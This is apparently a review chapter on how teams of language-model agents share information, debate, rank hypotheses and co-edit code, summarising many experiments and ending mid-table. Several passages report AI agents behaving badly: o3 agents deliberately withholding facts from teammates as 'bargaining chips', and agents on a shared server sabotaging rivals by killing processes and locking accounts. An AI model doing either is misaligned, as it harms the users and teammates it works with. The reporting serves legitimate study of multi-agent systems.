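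The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A script that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent as many, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50 per cent as many. Across the eight models tested, performance was almost unrelated to Chatbot Arena ratings, which are used as a measure of general ability (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship in either direction, but a designer can't assume that a more capable model will share more.

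A low score could mean that agents were unwilling to share or bad at requesting information and submitting tasks. To tell which, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the harness sent every necessary request and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the harness answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. Agents that do badly in the first version and well in the second are probably unwilling to share. The opposite pattern suggests they are willing but ask or submit badly.

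The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the script's total. The last two columns show the effect of stating the best policy in the prompt and of giving the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it shared.

| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit policy | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
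| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |

The first three models look unwilling to share, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at requesting and submitting. But if the o3-mini agents were simply withholding information, automatic requests should not have cut their output from 50 to 17 per cent. Without automation, they answered about 95 per cent of requests truthfully. With automatic requests, they still answered 77 per cent, but the share of tasks they submitted once they had all the pieces fell from 95 to 61 per cent. The extra requests may have distracted them from their own tasks, so the method doesn't separate willingness from ability as cleanly as Yadav and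 colleagues suggest.

The evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately is stronger. Yadav and colleagues searched the private notes that agents wrote each round for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting their own tasks first. These appeared in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes, 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and the agents had no need to trade. The notes fit the low rate of sharing, though written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acts as it does.

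The two remedies also affected the models differently. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, while the explicit policy helped it less. Yadav and colleagues conclude that incentives help agents that are unwilling to share, and explicit policies help those that carry out the task badly. GPT-5-mini fits this less well, because the automation test suggested that it was unwilling, yet the explicit policy doubled its output and helped more than the bonus. A designer can try a policy first, since it takes only a few lines in the prompt. A bonus also needs a rule against paying for duplicates, because some models began sending information that nobody had requested.

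### Two halves of a maze

Even willing agents can misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents copies of the same six-by-six maze. Each copy hid about half the cells, but together they showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could describe the maze however they liked. They scored 1 if they reached the goal, and otherwise the fraction by which they had shortened the route to it.

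Each of the 32 models also solved mazes alone, both with the full map and with the two half-maps. The half-maps make the better baseline, because a lone agent must combine the same information as a pair. About a third of the models did worse with half-maps than with a full map. But nearly all did significantly worse when working with a copy of themselves, including models that had solved almost every maze alone. The comparison is imperfect because a lone agent could review its solution and didn't need a partner's consent to move.

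In one failed exchange, two Grok 3 agents identified cells by their coordinates, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. Neither agent noticed the difference, because the coordinates of the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order. The agents shared their maps as intended but combined them incorrectly.

Scores also depended on which agent spoke first. A pair of o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one opening message, o3 wrote out its map row by row, explained how it numbered the cells and asked about particular hidden ones. In another exchange, GPT-4.1-mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, and o3 adopted its looser style, planning one step at a time.

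Davidson and colleagues then had o3 start the conversation with a weaker model before replacing o3 with a second copy of that model. The two weak agents did much better than a pair without o3's help, although o3 had seen only half the maze and so couldn't have given away the solution. Bringing o3 in later helped less, especially after the weak agents had talked for a long time. A designer who controls both agents can get some of the same benefit by fixing the message format in advance. Davidson and colleagues left the format open because agents built by different organisations may not share one.

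### Choosing what to send, and when

Agents can push facts to everyone or wait for requests. Pushing suits hidden profiles, since an agent can't ask for a fact it doesn't know exists. But when every agent has long documents, pushing them gives all the others a lot to read. Each agent can instead publish a short list of what it holds, like Yadav and colleagues' directory, and answer requests for details. An extra instruction may improve those requests. *BASIS* (2026) instructs agents to consider what others may know or lack, and to separate what they have observed from how they interpret it.

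Sending raw evidence takes more tokens than sending conclusions, but sending only conclusions can leave out evidence the group needs. In the supplier example, four messages that read "I prefer A" contain none of the evidence for B. In the evacuation task, the leader who knows about the dam can't draw the right conclusion until another leader mentions the river. If a full document is too long, an agent can send the relevant passage with its conclusion, so others can combine the passage with what they know.

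Agents should usually share facts before they state preferences. Once they have announced preferences, they may agree early or start proposing compromises, as the teams with one expert did. One of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups compared preferences and chose a candidate without mentioning any facts. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that people were more likely to identify the best option after listing and organising all the information about each one. A harness can do the same for agents by collecting their facts in a table before asking any of them for an answer.

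A controller can also watch for early agreement. The one in *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asks agents after each message how likely they think each answer is. It flags possible premature consensus when the average belief in the leading answer exceeds 70 per cent early in the discussion but the latest message added little new evidence. The controller can then challenge the leading answer, ask a dissenter to explain, or request an unshared fact from the agent that has spoken least. In tests with 12 models on hidden-profile tasks, this method was more accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion.

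The method also takes a lot of computation, because the controller tries every possible step before choosing one. With four agents and four possible steps, that means four trial messages and 16 updated beliefs for every message that enters the transcript. The method's statistical guarantee only limits how far the chosen step falls short of the best available one on the controller's own measure of progress. It does not guarantee a correct answer. A designer could use the warning rule without the trial messages.

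Finally, each fact should carry a record of its source. Otherwise agents may mistake repetition for independent support, as happened when the tallies were summed in the supplier example. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes some human failures to this mistake. If every fact has an identifier, the harness can count it once however often agents repeat it.

Source records also help agents decide what to believe. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies because the reports overlapped. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting would help with hidden profiles but make them easier to deceive. Only one agent holds a private fact,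 so the others have no second report to check it against. That agent should therefore attach the supporting document or measurement where possible.

### Why not give one agent everything?

In these experiments, single agents with all the information usually did much better than groups that had to pool it. A designer should normally use a single agent if it is allowed to read everything and has room for it. Babu and colleagues report that their groups with a controller sometimes beat a baseline in which every agent had all the evidence. But the controller needs many extra calls, so a fairer comparison would be with one fully informed agent given the same budget.

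One agent may be unable to read everything, as with the two warehouse notes, because it lacks access rights or the documents are too long. Davidson and colleagues also mention privacy rules, and the agents may belong to different companies that would not give their files to a single agent.

Privacy restricts what the agents can tell each other as well as what they can read. Even the final answer can reveal private information. In the warehouse example, an agent that knows its own note and learns whether the two notes disagree can work out what the other note contains. The designer therefore has to check whether the permitted messages are enough to solve the problem and whether the answer reveals anything private.

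Agents with separate owners may also gain from withholding information. In the experiments with language models, the agents had a common goal and some still failed to share what they knew, so the results may be too optimistic for agents that represent competing companies.

Context limits are a weaker reason to use a group. One agent can read the documents in turn, take notes and search them again when necessary. Its notes may leave out details, but so do the messages between agents in a group. A designer should compare the two approaches at equal cost before splitting the documents among agents.

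## Combining a shared aim with mutual criticism

Agents that only pool facts have no particular reason to check them, and telling agents to win gives them a reason to hide some. Hybrid structures are meant to get agents to share facts while still having someone criticize the conclusions. The error-spotting experiments by Chen and colleagues are the closest to a direct test, because they compare competitive and consensus-seeking protocols with a collaborative one, which is a hybrid. Chen and colleagues also have a theory of why the collaborative protocol should do best.

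### Three payoffs and a ranking

In the theory, agents A and B start with different answers to a yes-or-no question. Y is the true answer, X₀ is what the agents wrote before the debate, and M is what they write during it. An ideal judge makes the best possible guess from whatever it reads. R(X₀) is the judge's chance of being wrong when it reads only X₀.

In competitive debate, where each agent wants the judge to choose its answer, the first proposition states that

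error(competitive) = R(X₀)

so the debate adds nothing. The judge can always ignore the transcript, so its error can't rise above R(X₀). It can't fall below R(X₀) either, because debaters who can argue equally well for anything end up in a babbling equilibrium.

In consensus-seeking debate, where both agents want their answers to match, Chen and colleagues assume that the search for agreement removes everything the agents disagree about and leaves a filtered transcript, M∩. The second proposition is

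R(X₀, M∩) ≥ R(X₀, M)

because part of a transcript can't contain more information than the whole. In the bakery example, two agents might agree that the arithmetic works but not that the missing discount matters. The filter would then remove the one fact the judge needs.

In collaborative debate, agents earn their payoff by adding information about Y. According to the third proposition, the judge's error is at most R(X₀), and strictly lower whenever the messages carry any new information about Y. Together, the propositions give a ranking:

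error(collaborative) ≤ R(X₀, M∩) ≤ R(X₀) = error(competitive)

This ranking follows partly from how Chen and colleagues set up the comparison, taking the worst equilibrium for competition and the best one for the other two structures. In the worst equilibrium for consensus-seeking, both agents might answer "no error" every time. They would always agree and earn the highest possible payoff but give the judge no information, so consensus-seeking would do no better than competition. Collaboration avoids this problem only because its payoff is defined as information about the truth.

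The claim of a strict improvement also requires that new information can change the judge's verdict, since otherwise the judge makes just as many errors. Suppose the judge is 90 per cent sure that a response contains an error, and a message will raise this to 95 per cent with probability 2/3 or lower it to 80 per cent with probability 1/3. The message is informative, but the verdict is "error" either way, so the judge is still right 90 per cent of the time.

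Two other assumptions are doubtful in practice. The ranking treats M∩ as a filtered version of the collaborative transcript, but agents with different aims would write different messages. The theory also assumes that debaters can argue equally well for anything, which they can't if the harness checks their quotations. The theory explains how each structure could fail, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

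### Debating only after a disagreement

The working protocol starts with a gate:

1. Each agent examines the response alone and answers "error" or "no error".
2. If the answers match, the harness returns that answer and there is no debate.
3. If they differ, each agent reads the other's case and writes down what it missed, normally for two rounds.
4. The harness checks the quotations, and a judge reads the transcript and decides.

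Chen and colleagues connect each instruction in the debaters' prompt to the theory. Asking each debater to fill in what the other missed should make messages informative. Checking quotations discourages debaters from inventing evidence, and the self-audit, in which a debater names one way its argument might fail, should reduce overconfidence. Debaters also state their confidence, which helps the judge decide how much weight to give each message.

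The gate saves money but caps accuracy. Suppose two agents check 100 responses. Both are right on 70, both are wrong on 10, and they disagree on 20, where A is right on 12 and B on 8. A alone scores 82. To beat A, the judge must settle at least 13 of the 20 disagreements correctly, and even a perfect judge would reach only 90, because the agents never discuss the ten mistakes they share. On a yes-or-no question, this cap equals the at-least-one-correct score. The gate is therefore most useful when the agents make different mistakes.

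### Results over ten runs

Chen and colleagues measured performance mainly with F2, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged responses that really contain an error) and recall (the share of errors that the system catches):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Recall counts for more than precision, which makes sense if missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. These are the average scores over ten random seeds when GPT-4o-mini worked with Llama 3.1 70B:

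| Method | F2 |
|---|---|
| Better single agent | 81.0 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 82.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |

Across the pairs of models, dropping competition raised the score by 12 to 37 points, while choosing collaboration over consensus-seeking added only 0.6 to 2.6. Collaboration's lead over a single agent was also small and depended on the partner. With a weaker partner, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.4 in collaboration, below its score alone. In an earlier single run, the pair with Llama led the better single agent by 4.1 points, but its average lead over ten runs was 2.5, so one run is not enough to measure effects of this size.

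Collaborative debate's small gain over consensus-seeking also took more tokens. Consensus-seeking debates used 6,600 to 9,500 tokens per item, depending on the task, which is between half and three quarters as many as collaborative debates used. Competitive debates also used more tokens than consensus-seeking ones and still did worse than a single agent, so a lack of computation doesn't explain their poor results. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, collaborative debate brought no gain.

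Collaborative debate scored about the same with GPT-4o-mini and Llama as judges, but a weak judge lowered its score. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated and a third judged, collaborative debate scored 80.9 and competitive debate 61.2. With the small Mistral 7B as judge, the scores fell to 74.4 and 53.2. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2, so collaboration didn't make up for identical debaters or a weak judge.

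Competition also did badly in another study where every agent could see the whole question. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested a debate with opposing sides and a moderator on two reasoning benchmarks with five models. The debate scored below a single agent in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, in one case by 26 points.

### What a high F2 can hide

About 62 per cent of the GPT-4 responses in the benchmark contain an error. A program that flagged every response would have a precision of 0.62, a recall of 1 and an F2 of about 89. This F2 is higher than any of the ten-run averages in the table above.

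Chen and colleagues also report F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Together, the two scores show how many responses each method flagged. The table below gives these counts for a single run on the 140 maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as judge.

| Method | Errors caught (of 87) | False alarms (of 53) | F2 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 87 | 53 | 89.1 | 62.1% |
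| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1 | 67.1% |
| Competitive debate | 57 | 27 | 66.0 | 59.3% |
| Collaborative debate | 87 | 48 | 90.1 | 65.7% |

The collaborative pair flagged 135 of the 140 responses. It had the highest F2, but gave fewer correct verdicts than GPT-4o-mini alone. It led competitive debate by 24 points on F2 but by only 6 points in correct verdicts. Competition seems to have made the judge much more willing to accept responses as fine, which F2 penalises heavily.

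The collaborative pair did better on another of the three tasks, checking whether a model had correctly judged if a question was answerable. It gave 63.6 per cent correct verdicts, compared with 58.6 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 52.1 for competitive debate. When every verdict on the two tasks counts equally, the figures are 64.6 per cent for collaboration, 62.9 for the single agent and 55.7 for competition. Competition is still worst, but 280 responses are too few to show whether collaboration is better than a single agent.

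Models can also flag a faulty problem for the wrong reason. When Llama and DeepSeek-R1 debated collaboratively, they flagged 84 of the 87 faulty maths problems. Yet in their transcripts they identified the human-annotated errors in only 29 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the type of error. Neither competitive debate nor either model alone did better on any type. A designer who needs to repair the errors should score the explanations as well as the flags.

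### Is it the aim or the instructions?

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the collaborative aim. Their evidence is that the average F2 fell only from 86.3 to 85.6 when they removed the checked quotations, the stated confidence and the self-audit together, whereas competitive debate scored 57.3. However, the 86.3 matches a run with Llama as judge, while the 57.3 comes from a run with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Competitive debate scored 80.2 with Llama as judge, so a fair comparison gives a difference of about 5 points rather than 28.

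The effect of removing the three components also varied by task. F2 fell from 89.0 to 84.1 on fact-checking, where debaters had a source text to quote, but rose from 79.7 to 82.8 on answerability, where they had none. Quotation checks are therefore worth including when the answer depends on a document, but they may not help when it doesn't.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the aim, because a prompt doesn't give a model a payoff. The collaborative debaters still had a side to defend and gained nothing by informing the judge. Their prompt also contained other instructions, such as running decisive tests on both sides, that might help competitive debaters too. A cleaner test would keep every instruction the same except the sentence that states the aim. Chen and colleagues suggest training debaters with a reward for information gain, which would give them a real payoff.

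The models are also old, since GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. A current model may need less help to find these errors, or may respond differently to an instruction to compete.

### When "debate" beats "consensus"

*Are Two Minds Better Than One?* (Stănescu, Chiper and colleagues, 2026) seems to reverse Chen and colleagues' ranking. It tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 30 prompts, half problem-solving and half fact-checking. On average, a single agent got 64.9 per cent right, "consensus" 71.6 and "debate" 78.3.

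In the debate version, one agent wrote a plan, a critic attempted the solution and recorded where it disagreed with the plan, and a judge chose between them. In the consensus version, a researcher and a verifier each gave an answer and stated their confidence in it, and an aggregator combined the answers. The debate was not competitive, because neither version told an agent to make its own answer win. Both versions divided the work into proposing, checking and deciding. The study therefore compares two hybrids, and its results don't conflict with the finding that competition does harm.

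Debate also led consensus by only four answers out of 60, with two models each answering 30 prompts per method. The whole lead came from fact-checking, where debate scored 83.3 per cent and consensus 70. Stănescu and colleagues recommend debate for fact-checking and consensus for problem-solving, but the two methods tied on problem-solving at 76.6 per cent.

The results also do not show that a second agent is worth the extra tokens. Both versions made three calls per question and used at least three times as many tokens as the single agent, which answered once and was not told to reason in steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, telling a single agent to reason in steps was enough to remove most of debate's advantage. Stănescu and colleagues would have needed to give the single agent three attempts, or ask it to plan and check its own work, to find out whether separate roles add anything.

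They also noticed that the judge sometimes preferred a long, confident answer to a short, correct one. In response, they tightened the instructions on output format. They also suggest that judges score each criterion separately and read only the final answers.

### Giving the critics the same evidence

Criticism helps little if neither agent knows the relevant fact. *Learning to Break* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by giving two debaters a shared pool of evidence. For every question, the harness collected five passages from Wikipedia and five Google results. Before each turn, a debater selected up to three items that might help, or reported that it had found none. The debaters first answered independently, then read each other's answers and revised their own, for up to three rounds in total. A judge stopped the discussion once the debaters agreed, and a summariser wrote the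 final answer.

The table gives the percentages correct with Qwen1.5-72B. GPT-4 graded all the answers except those on FEVER, a fact-checking test with fixed answer categories.

| Test | One agent with retrieval | Debate without retrieval | Debate with shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2 | 79.6 | 87.4 |
| Natural Questions | 71.0 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| HotpotQA | 53.8 | 54.8 | 62.2 |
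| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.4 | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| FEVER | 66.8 | 51.6 | 68.6 |

The combination did best on every test with this model, but retrieval alone did better on FEVER with both of the other models. Wang and colleagues also found that shared evidence made the debaters' agreement more reliable. On 2WikiMultihopQA, debaters without evidence ended up agreeing on 96.6 per cent of questions, but they agreed on the right answer for only 27.2 per cent of all questions. With evidence, they agreed slightly less often (93.2 per cent) but agreed on the right answer more often (34.2 per cent).

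It is less clear that the debate itself was necessary, because the debaters could choose which retrieved passages to read, while the single agent received all of them, including irrelevant ones. The debate did worse when Wang and colleagues removed the selection step. On medical questions, a single agent's score fell from 65.9 to 52.4 per cent when it received all the passages, while the debate with evidence selection reached 70.9 per cent. The comparison lacks a single agent that also selects its evidence before answering.

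The judge at least shortened the discussion by stopping it once the agents agreed, so the system used 27.5 per cent fewer output tokens than Du and colleagues' debate.

*LEGO* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2023) is another early hybrid, in which agents gather knowledge before they criticise. It uses five roles to explain why one event led to another. In one example, a Chinese fleet sailed home before the southwest monsoon in 1433 and didn't stop at Ceylon or southern India. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 both produced the explanation that the fleet was making good time and had no need to stop. The reference explanation is that a monsoon was striking the region and the fleet wanted to avoid the storm.

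In LEGO, one analyst starts from the cause and another from the effect. They take turns asking a "knowledge master" for background, such as when the monsoon arrives. An explainer then drafts an answer. A critic checks whether the draft merely repeats the cause and effect, and adds missing facts or common sense. The explainer revises, and the cycle repeats a fixed number of times. In the monsoon example, the critic's fact about the season leads the explainer to drop its claim about good time. The LEGO paper reports that the system outperformed its baselines on two sets of causal questions.

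The weak point is the knowledge master, a language model that answers from memory. He and colleagues chose this design because searches often return nothing useful, and they cite evidence that generated background texts contain the right answer more often than retrieved ones. But in their own example, the knowledge master says the fleet sailed home from East Africa, while in the historical account they give, it left from Hormuz. The critic uses the same background, so it cannot independently catch such a mistake. Wang and colleagues' pool is safer in this respect because its contents come from outside the models.

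### Using confidence to decide when to debate

Chen and colleagues' gate needs two answers to every question, but Eo and colleagues' often needs only one. A first agent answers, and the harness calculates its confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its response. If this confidence is above a threshold, the harness accepts the answer. Otherwise, two more agents answer, and each of the three revises its answer after seeing the others' responses and confidence scores. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer.

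With a vote, a question takes one call if the agent is confident and six if it isn't. If the harness sends a fraction p of questions to debate, the average cost is 1 + 5p calls. These are some of the results on 229 questions from StrategyQA:

| Model | One agent (1 call) | Self-consistency (9 calls) | Always debate (6 calls) | Debate if unsure (calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 71.2 (2.5) |
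| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 80.8 (1.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 (1.1) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.4 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 77.7 (2.6) |

Unlike the savings, the gains in accuracy are unclear. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average of 1.07 calls per question means that only about three of the 229 questions went to debate, yet the system got five more right than the single agent. Debate can account for at most three of these, so something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt for the first answer.

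In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, always debating and never debating gave the same accuracy, and using the gate produced one more correct answer than either. Hiding the confidence scores from the debaters reduced the number of correct answers by seven. Adding the gate to Du and colleagues' form of debate raised accuracy from 80.3 to 83.4 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B, but slightly lowered it with Qwen. The gate is best seen as a way to get about the same accuracy for less money.

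A confidence gate lets a mistake through when one agent is confidently wrong, and a disagreement gate does when two agents make the same mistake. Token probabilities also partly measure how predictable the wording is, rather than whether the answer is right. A designer can run either gate on questions with known answers and count the errors among those that skip the debate. Improving the debate won't fix these errors, because the questions never reach it.

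### Mixing agreeable and contrary agents

Some designers try to get the right amount of criticism by giving agents different temperaments. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for eight levels, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. They tried every combination in two-agent discussions.

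They recommend mixing the two types, since agents that were all very agreeable usually did worst. Their results on CommonsenseQA give this advice only weak support:

| Pair | No temperament set | Worst combination | Best combination | Qwen3-32B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B agents | 83.6 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 85.5 |

In the pair with different models, the best combination was two troublemakers rather than a mixture of temperaments. It scored about one point higher than the unmodified pair, though luck probably contributed because it was the best of 81 combinations. The pair still did worse than Qwen alone. Temperament mattered more on MMLU Pro, where the best and worst combinations of the same two models differed by 5.9 points.

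Adding a judge made a larger difference. With no temperaments set, a judge running on Qwen raised the mixed pair's score from 81.0 to 86.5 on CommonsenseQA and from 65.8 to 72.3 on MMLU Pro. One likely reason is that two agents who still disagree can't settle the question by voting. With three agents, two on Qwen and one on Llama, the judge added only about one point on each test. The judge's temperament hardly affected the scores.

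These results fit Qian's finding that hostile instructions change the tone of a discussion much more than its outcome. A designer with two agents should therefore provide a way to break ties before trying out personalities.

### Tournaments that rank proposals

Open-ended work, such as proposing a scientific hypothesis, has no list of answers to vote on. One solution is to have the agents share a goal while their proposals compete, much as hypotheses did in Hearsay-II.

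*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that applies this idea to research. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and a reflection agent criticises them. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in a tournament of simulated scientific debates. An evolution agent improves the hypotheses, another agent measures how closely they are related, and a meta-review agent produces a high-level analysis that informs later work. A supervisor allocates computing resources, and the scientist can add ideas or objections at any point.

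The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. A win raises the rating, and a win against a highly rated opponent raises it more. The agents can then spend more effort on promising hypotheses and learn from patterns in the wins and losses.

Gottweis and colleagues report that several components helped when tested separately. Letting the reflection agent search the literature prevented hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. The debate prompt improved the rankings and reduced the bias towards hypotheses in a particular position in the comparison. Repeated revision by the evolution agent also improved quality.

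Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as Co-Scientist used more computation. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, its hypotheses were eventually rated above both the experts' best guesses and the answers of single models such as OpenAI's o1. These comparisons used Co-Scientist's own ratings, which show that later hypotheses won more of its tournaments but don't establish that they were more often true. A ranking agent that consistently rated detailed proposals higher could produce the same rise. Two of the single models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1, were competitive while using far less computation.

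Outside judgements are therefore more important. In a blind comparison on 11 goals, experts rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses highest for novelty and impact and preferred them overall. Laboratory tests supported some of its proposals. Several existing drugs and drug combinations that it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells in vitro, and new targets for treating liver fibrosis showed promising effects in lab-grown liver tissue. It also proposed that certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species by using the tails of different viruses, which matched a result that researchers had already found but not yet published.

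Experts took part in all three studies. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the leukaemia results justify the limited claim that the system produced candidates that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings. The results don't establish a treatment, and they provide even less evidence about the tournament, because a candidate that works in the laboratory would have worked whether it came from a tournament or a single model.

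Researchers could test the tournament structure by giving one strong model the same tools and computing budget, having it write and revise a long list of hypotheses, and asking blinded experts to compare its best ones with the tournament's. They could also run the tournament without the critics. Until someone runs these experiments, the case for tournaments rests mainly on tests of separate components, and designers should check a sample of the rankings against outside evidence.

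## Sharing findings in long-running agent teams

Most of the tasks discussed so far end after a few rounds of messages, but agents also work on problems that take much longer. In Google's (2026) framework, for example, teams of agents collaborate and criticise one another's work for hours or days. These teams produce findings throughout, so the designer has to decide how much of the others' findings each agent should see, and when.

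### Forums, stores and repositories

On a forum, agents post messages that all the others can read. This suits warnings, requests and half-finished ideas, but old posts pile up. A store holds finished results, such as scores, papers or proofs, and agents usually search it. A code repository holds the product itself. Each agent edits its own copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared version. If two agents have changed the same lines, someone has to resolve the merge conflict.

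When every agent reads every other agent's notes, the total amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. If n agents each post a note of k tokens, they read n(n − 1)k tokens in total per round. With 300-token notes, that is 6,000 tokens for five agents and 594,000 for 45. The notes also take up space in each agent's context and can distract it from its own work.

Searching a store of findings takes less compute than reading all of it, but an agent may not know what to search for. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried three ways for a team of research agents to share findings. Keyword search and a remote search tool both did worse than copying all the findings into each agent's own workspace, where it could browse and come across things it would not have looked for. This result comes from development runs, not a full experiment.

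### Searching for software flaws

Many agents can look for security flaws at once, because each can read different files. In August 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to compare two ways of organising such a search. In one, independent agents each searched an assigned section of code. In the other, 45 agents with identical prompts shared a forum and could look anywhere in 15 open-source projects. These agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new.

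| | Independent agents | Agents with a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Flaws per million tokens, assigned area only | 3.2 | about 5 |

The forum group found three times as many flaws per token, but about half of them were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. The last row divides the group's finds in those directories by all its tokens, including those used elsewhere, so it may understate the group's efficiency. But Anthropic's chart counts tokens that the models wrote, so it probably leaves out the tokens they read on the forum.

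Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Its members built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and searched wherever they expected to find the most flaws. Agents with assigned sections also had to search code that looked less promising. Someone trying to secure a program has good reason to use both methods.

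The experiment can't show how much the forum itself helped, because the two groups also differed in where they could search. A fairer test would let the independent agents search anywhere and give them the same 27 million tokens.

### Editing the same code

If one agent misses a flaw, the others can still do their work, but when agents write a program together, one agent's change can break another's.

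*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study of coding pairs, tested this with 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent in a pair had to add one feature and could see only its own assignment. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. The harness then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

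Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of the single agent. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced merge conflicts for most models, but pairs that could communicate did not have significantly different success rates from pairs that couldn't. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Their changes merged without conflicts, but the task failed.

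The researchers also read the records of 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 per cent, an agent carried on as if its partner's announced work did not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. In the other 26 per cent, communication broke down, for instance because a question went unanswered. Stanford HAI quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a merge conflict, and the partner went ahead anyway.

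Pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29.4 per cent of cases, compared with 51.5 per cent for the others. Early planning may help, but pairs that plan early may also be better organised in other ways. Improving the prompt helped only marginally. Khatua and colleagues suggest three fixes that still need testing: having agents paste the exact function signatures they will use, name the place where new code will go, and test the combined program before declaring it finished.

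Those models date from 2025, and newer ones handle shared code differently. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared repository and 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

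Agents can sensibly divide a project by working in separate files, so limited code sharing is not necessarily a failure. But all the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and hard-to-learn rules. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Anthropic did not report how a single agent would have done, so the poor games may be due more to the models' weakness at game design than to their teamwork.

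Agents working for different users may share a server but have different goals. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon began sabotaging one another, for example by shutting down rival processes or locking accounts. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often asked a human to decide, which is the right outcome when users have given incompatible instructions.

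### Research with and without earlier findings

Measuring the value of sharing requires running the same agents with and without access to one another's results. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) came close to this with *AgentRxiv*, a server where teams of agents upload research papers and search for earlier ones. Each team, or laboratory, ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and looked for prompting methods that would raise GPT-4o-mini's score on the 500 maths problems of MATH-500. Before writing a paper, a laboratory normally read five earlier papers from the server and five from the human literature.

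| Condition | Best accuracy (%) |
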